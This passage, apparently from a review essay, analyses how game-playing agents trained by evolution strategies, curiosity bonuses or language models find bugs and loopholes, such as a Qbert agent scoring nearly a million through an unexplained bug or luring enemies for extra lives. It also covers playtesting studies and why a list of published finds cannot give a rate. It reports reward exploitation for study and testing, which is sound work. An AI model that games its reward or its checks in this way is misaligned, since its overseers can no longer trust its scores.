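In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy, with neither curiosity nor competition. The method starts with one network and makes 798 slightly altered copies. Each copy plays one game, and a weighted average of the 50 best becomes the next network. The program ranks the copies by score, but they never meet in a game, so no copy has to respond to what another has learned.

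In the arcade game *Qbert*, one trained agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink, the game did not advance, and the score rose to nearly 1 million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found the behaviour by watching the agent play and say they don't know why it works.

Even the network that found the bug couldn't exploit it reliably. It scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games, which had slightly different starts. Its average was 263,242 points, but it probably never scored close to that in any single game. If the 22 poor games averaged 10,000 points, the other eight must have averaged about 960,000. A researcher who watched only one game would have had a 73% chance of missing the bug.

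It is just as hard to say how often training leads to the bug. In the main experiment, one of the three networks trained on *Qbert* used it regularly. The other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points, far too low for regular use. But Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tried averaging the best 10, 20, 100, 200 or 400 copies, apparently with three runs for each, so the bug they describe could be one find in as many as 18 runs.

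They also describe a *Qbert* agent that lures an enemy into following it off the edge. The agent loses a life, but the points for killing the enemy are enough to earn another, so it keeps repeating the trick. This exploits the game's rules rather than a bug, although the designers may not have intended it.

*Qbert* is a useful control because an agent trained on the score alone found a serious bug in it. When competing or curious agents find a loophole, the discovery alone doesn't show that competition or curiosity was responsible, because an agent trained on the ordinary reward for the same number of steps might have found it too.

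### Curiosity as a games tester

Games companies have a practical reason to want agents that find faults. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used curiosity for this purpose at Electronic Arts. They built a map 500 metres long and 500 metres wide, with jumps, climbable walls and elevators, and planted some faults in it. They then trained 320 agents in parallel with a count-based bonus:

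R = 0.5 × (1 − N/500)

Here N is the number of visits to the nearest recorded position, and the agents share one set of counts. A position counts as new only if it is more than 5 metres from every recorded one. The reward is about 0.5 for a new position, 0.25 for the 250th visit and zero for the 500th. Each episode lasts the equivalent of one minute of play, and agents tend to restart at places they have seldom visited.

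The agents covered about 90% of the map in around 24 hours. Agents that moved at random reached only the easy areas, even though they restarted in the same way, so the learned skills made a real difference. Some of the faults that Gordillo and colleagues describe were ones they had not planted:

| Fault | Planted? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a wall that agents could walk through | Yes | The program recorded a route off the map |
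| Surfaces that freeze the player | Yes | Unusually many episodes ended there |
| Gap between two objects where the physics threw agents into the sky | No | The program recorded a route off the map |
| Corner that agents could climb instead of taking the elevator | No | A graph of connected positions showed a path |
| Gap between platforms where agents got stuck | No | Unusually many episodes ended there |

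The third fault closely resembles the ramp launches in hide-and-seek, but the curious agents found it without an opponent.

Most of the faults in the table let agents reach new places, which is what the bonus rewards. The bonus would not reward an agent for firing a gun that never runs out of bullets, or for slipping 2 metres through a wall into an area close to a recorded position. It discourages agents from getting stuck, because a stuck agent earns less and less, but the program still revealed where agents got stuck because it also logged where episodes ended.

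Gordillo and colleagues say their method found every sticking point they had planted. They give no total for the other faults and no rate of false alarms. They did not test competing agents, so their study shows that curiosity can find loopholes but not how it compares with competition.

Adding more agents can help even when they don't compete. In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) found that several curious agents working together covered more of a 3D game than a single agent, on three measures of coverage and in less time. A group of curious agents would therefore be a fairer baseline for a group of competing agents than a single curious agent.

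Exploring widely is not enough to find a fault, because something also has to recognise it. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates the exploring agent from the "test oracle", the rule or program that decides whether a behaviour is wrong. One of its examples is Wuji, a 2019 system that rewards both progress and exploration. Wuji's researchers studied 1,349 real bugs to build four oracles, then tested the system in two commercial combat games and found three new bugs, which the developers confirmed.

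Curious agents may also fail at testing unfinished games, which need testing most. *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) warns that bugs in these games can disrupt a curious agent's learning. For instance, a fault that keeps sending the agent to unpredictable places might hold its attention as a noisy television does. The paper adds that agents trained to play well may not be the best at finding bugs, which fits the blind spots that attackers found in strong self-play agents.

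However, some loopholes matter because they help a player win. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a case study on the ice hockey game *NHL26*, looks for exploits that let agents score very reliably. It aims to make the agents' behaviour more varied while preserving as much of their scoring ability as possible. An agent rewarded only for coverage might skate over the whole rink without finding a shot that reliably scores. A competitive agent has a direct incentive to look for such a shot, but so does a single agent rewarded for goals.

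### Searching for mechanics instead of bugs

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen et al., 2026) uses curiosity to learn how games work. The benchmark covers ten Game Boy games from five series, including *Pokémon* and *The Legend of Zelda*. The exploring agent's reward at each step is 1 minus the similarity between the current screen and the most similar screen in its memory. For example, the agent earns 0.05 if the closest match has a similarity of 0.95, and 0.6 if entering a new area lowers that similarity to 0.4.

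The program clears this memory at the start of each episode, so the same discovery earns the full reward every time. Agents often learned one route to a single rewarding event, such as entering a new map. To get more variety, Ashok and colleagues trained several generations and started each with the screens from earlier generations already in memory. This helps with finding loopholes, because an ordinary novelty bonus can fade before an agent has learned a behaviour and the program has recorded it. Here the reward lasts long enough for both, and the next generation then has to find different screens.

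A model that reads images and text then describes the recordings and writes a guide for each game. The guides raised task completion by up to 22% on some games but lowered it by 30% in the worst case. Ashok and colleagues say the games "cannot be cleared with curiosity alone", so they use curiosity to search the games rather than to train a complete player.

They report game mechanics, not bugs, and their method may even filter bugs out. The program ignores a group of recordings if the model can't identify the task they accomplish, and a recording of a character slipping through a wall could easily fall into such a group. The same search might be useful for testing if someone checked the ignored recordings.

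Some recent game-testing systems use language models instead of a novelty bonus. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes one called TITAN, which had neither a learning rival nor a curiosity reward. It found a character that could pass through walls and floors into an empty void, an action that froze the game, and a quest that required six kills but ended after five. The paper attributes these discoveries to the agent leaving the prescribed path and trying unusual actions.

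### Why a list of finds can't give a rate

It is tempting to count the published examples for each method and declare a winner. The trouble is that a list of examples contains only the successes. To turn it into a rate, one would also need to know how many runs found nothing and how many finds went unreported. Suppose the true figures were these:

| Invented figures | Competition | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
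| Training runs | 1,000 | 400 |
| Runs that find a loophole | 50 (5%) | 80 (20%) |
| Share of finds that researchers notice and publish | 80% | 10% |
| Published examples | 40 | 8 |

Published examples from competition outnumber those from curiosity by five to one, although curiosity finds loopholes at four times the rate. The same 40 and 8 examples could also appear if competition had the higher rate. If 200 of the 1,000 competitive runs found a loophole and researchers published a fifth of them, the list would contain 40. If eight of the 400 curious runs found one and researchers published them all, it would contain eight. Competition's rate would then be ten times curiosity's. Sorting a public list of examples by training method would not show which situation was real.

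Loopholes are probably reported unevenly. Agents surfing on boxes make an entertaining video, and game testers look for bugs on purpose, but researchers who want a fair score on *Montezuma's Revenge* treat a bug as a nuisance to remove. The rope-and-skull bug appears in an appendix, and the paper's main results would have read much the same without it.

The environments differ too. An environment with movable ramps, boxes and walls gives agents many ways to exploit the physics, while *Pong* gives them only two paddles and a ball. If one environment has 20 faults within reach and another has two, the number found depends more on the environment than on the agents. The studies of hide-and-seek, Electronic Arts' test map and *Qbert* each used a different training method, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the environment.

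Experiments with few runs can also miss loopholes. If a method finds a loophole in 20% of runs, an experiment with three runs has a 51% chance of missing it. Three runs are common in this research, so even an honest report of no loopholes would be weak evidence that the method rarely finds them.

Planting bugs solves part of the problem, because researchers then know how many of them there were to find. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), language-model agents complete quests and report anything that looks wrong. A second model, which can read the game's code and the list of planted bugs, then classifies each report as a planted bug, a real bug that nobody planted, a false alarm or a report it can't settle.

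Suppose a game has 20 planted bugs, and an agent files 16 reports. Eight match planted bugs, three describe other real bugs and five are false alarms. The agent has found 40% of the planted bugs, and 69% of its reports are correct. The three extra bugs are probably the most useful to the developers, but a detection rate can't be calculated for unplanted bugs because nobody knows how many the game contains. Planted bugs are also limited to what people can think of in advance. An agent that finds most of them might still miss something like the blinking platforms in *Qbert*, which the researchers could not explain even after seeing them.
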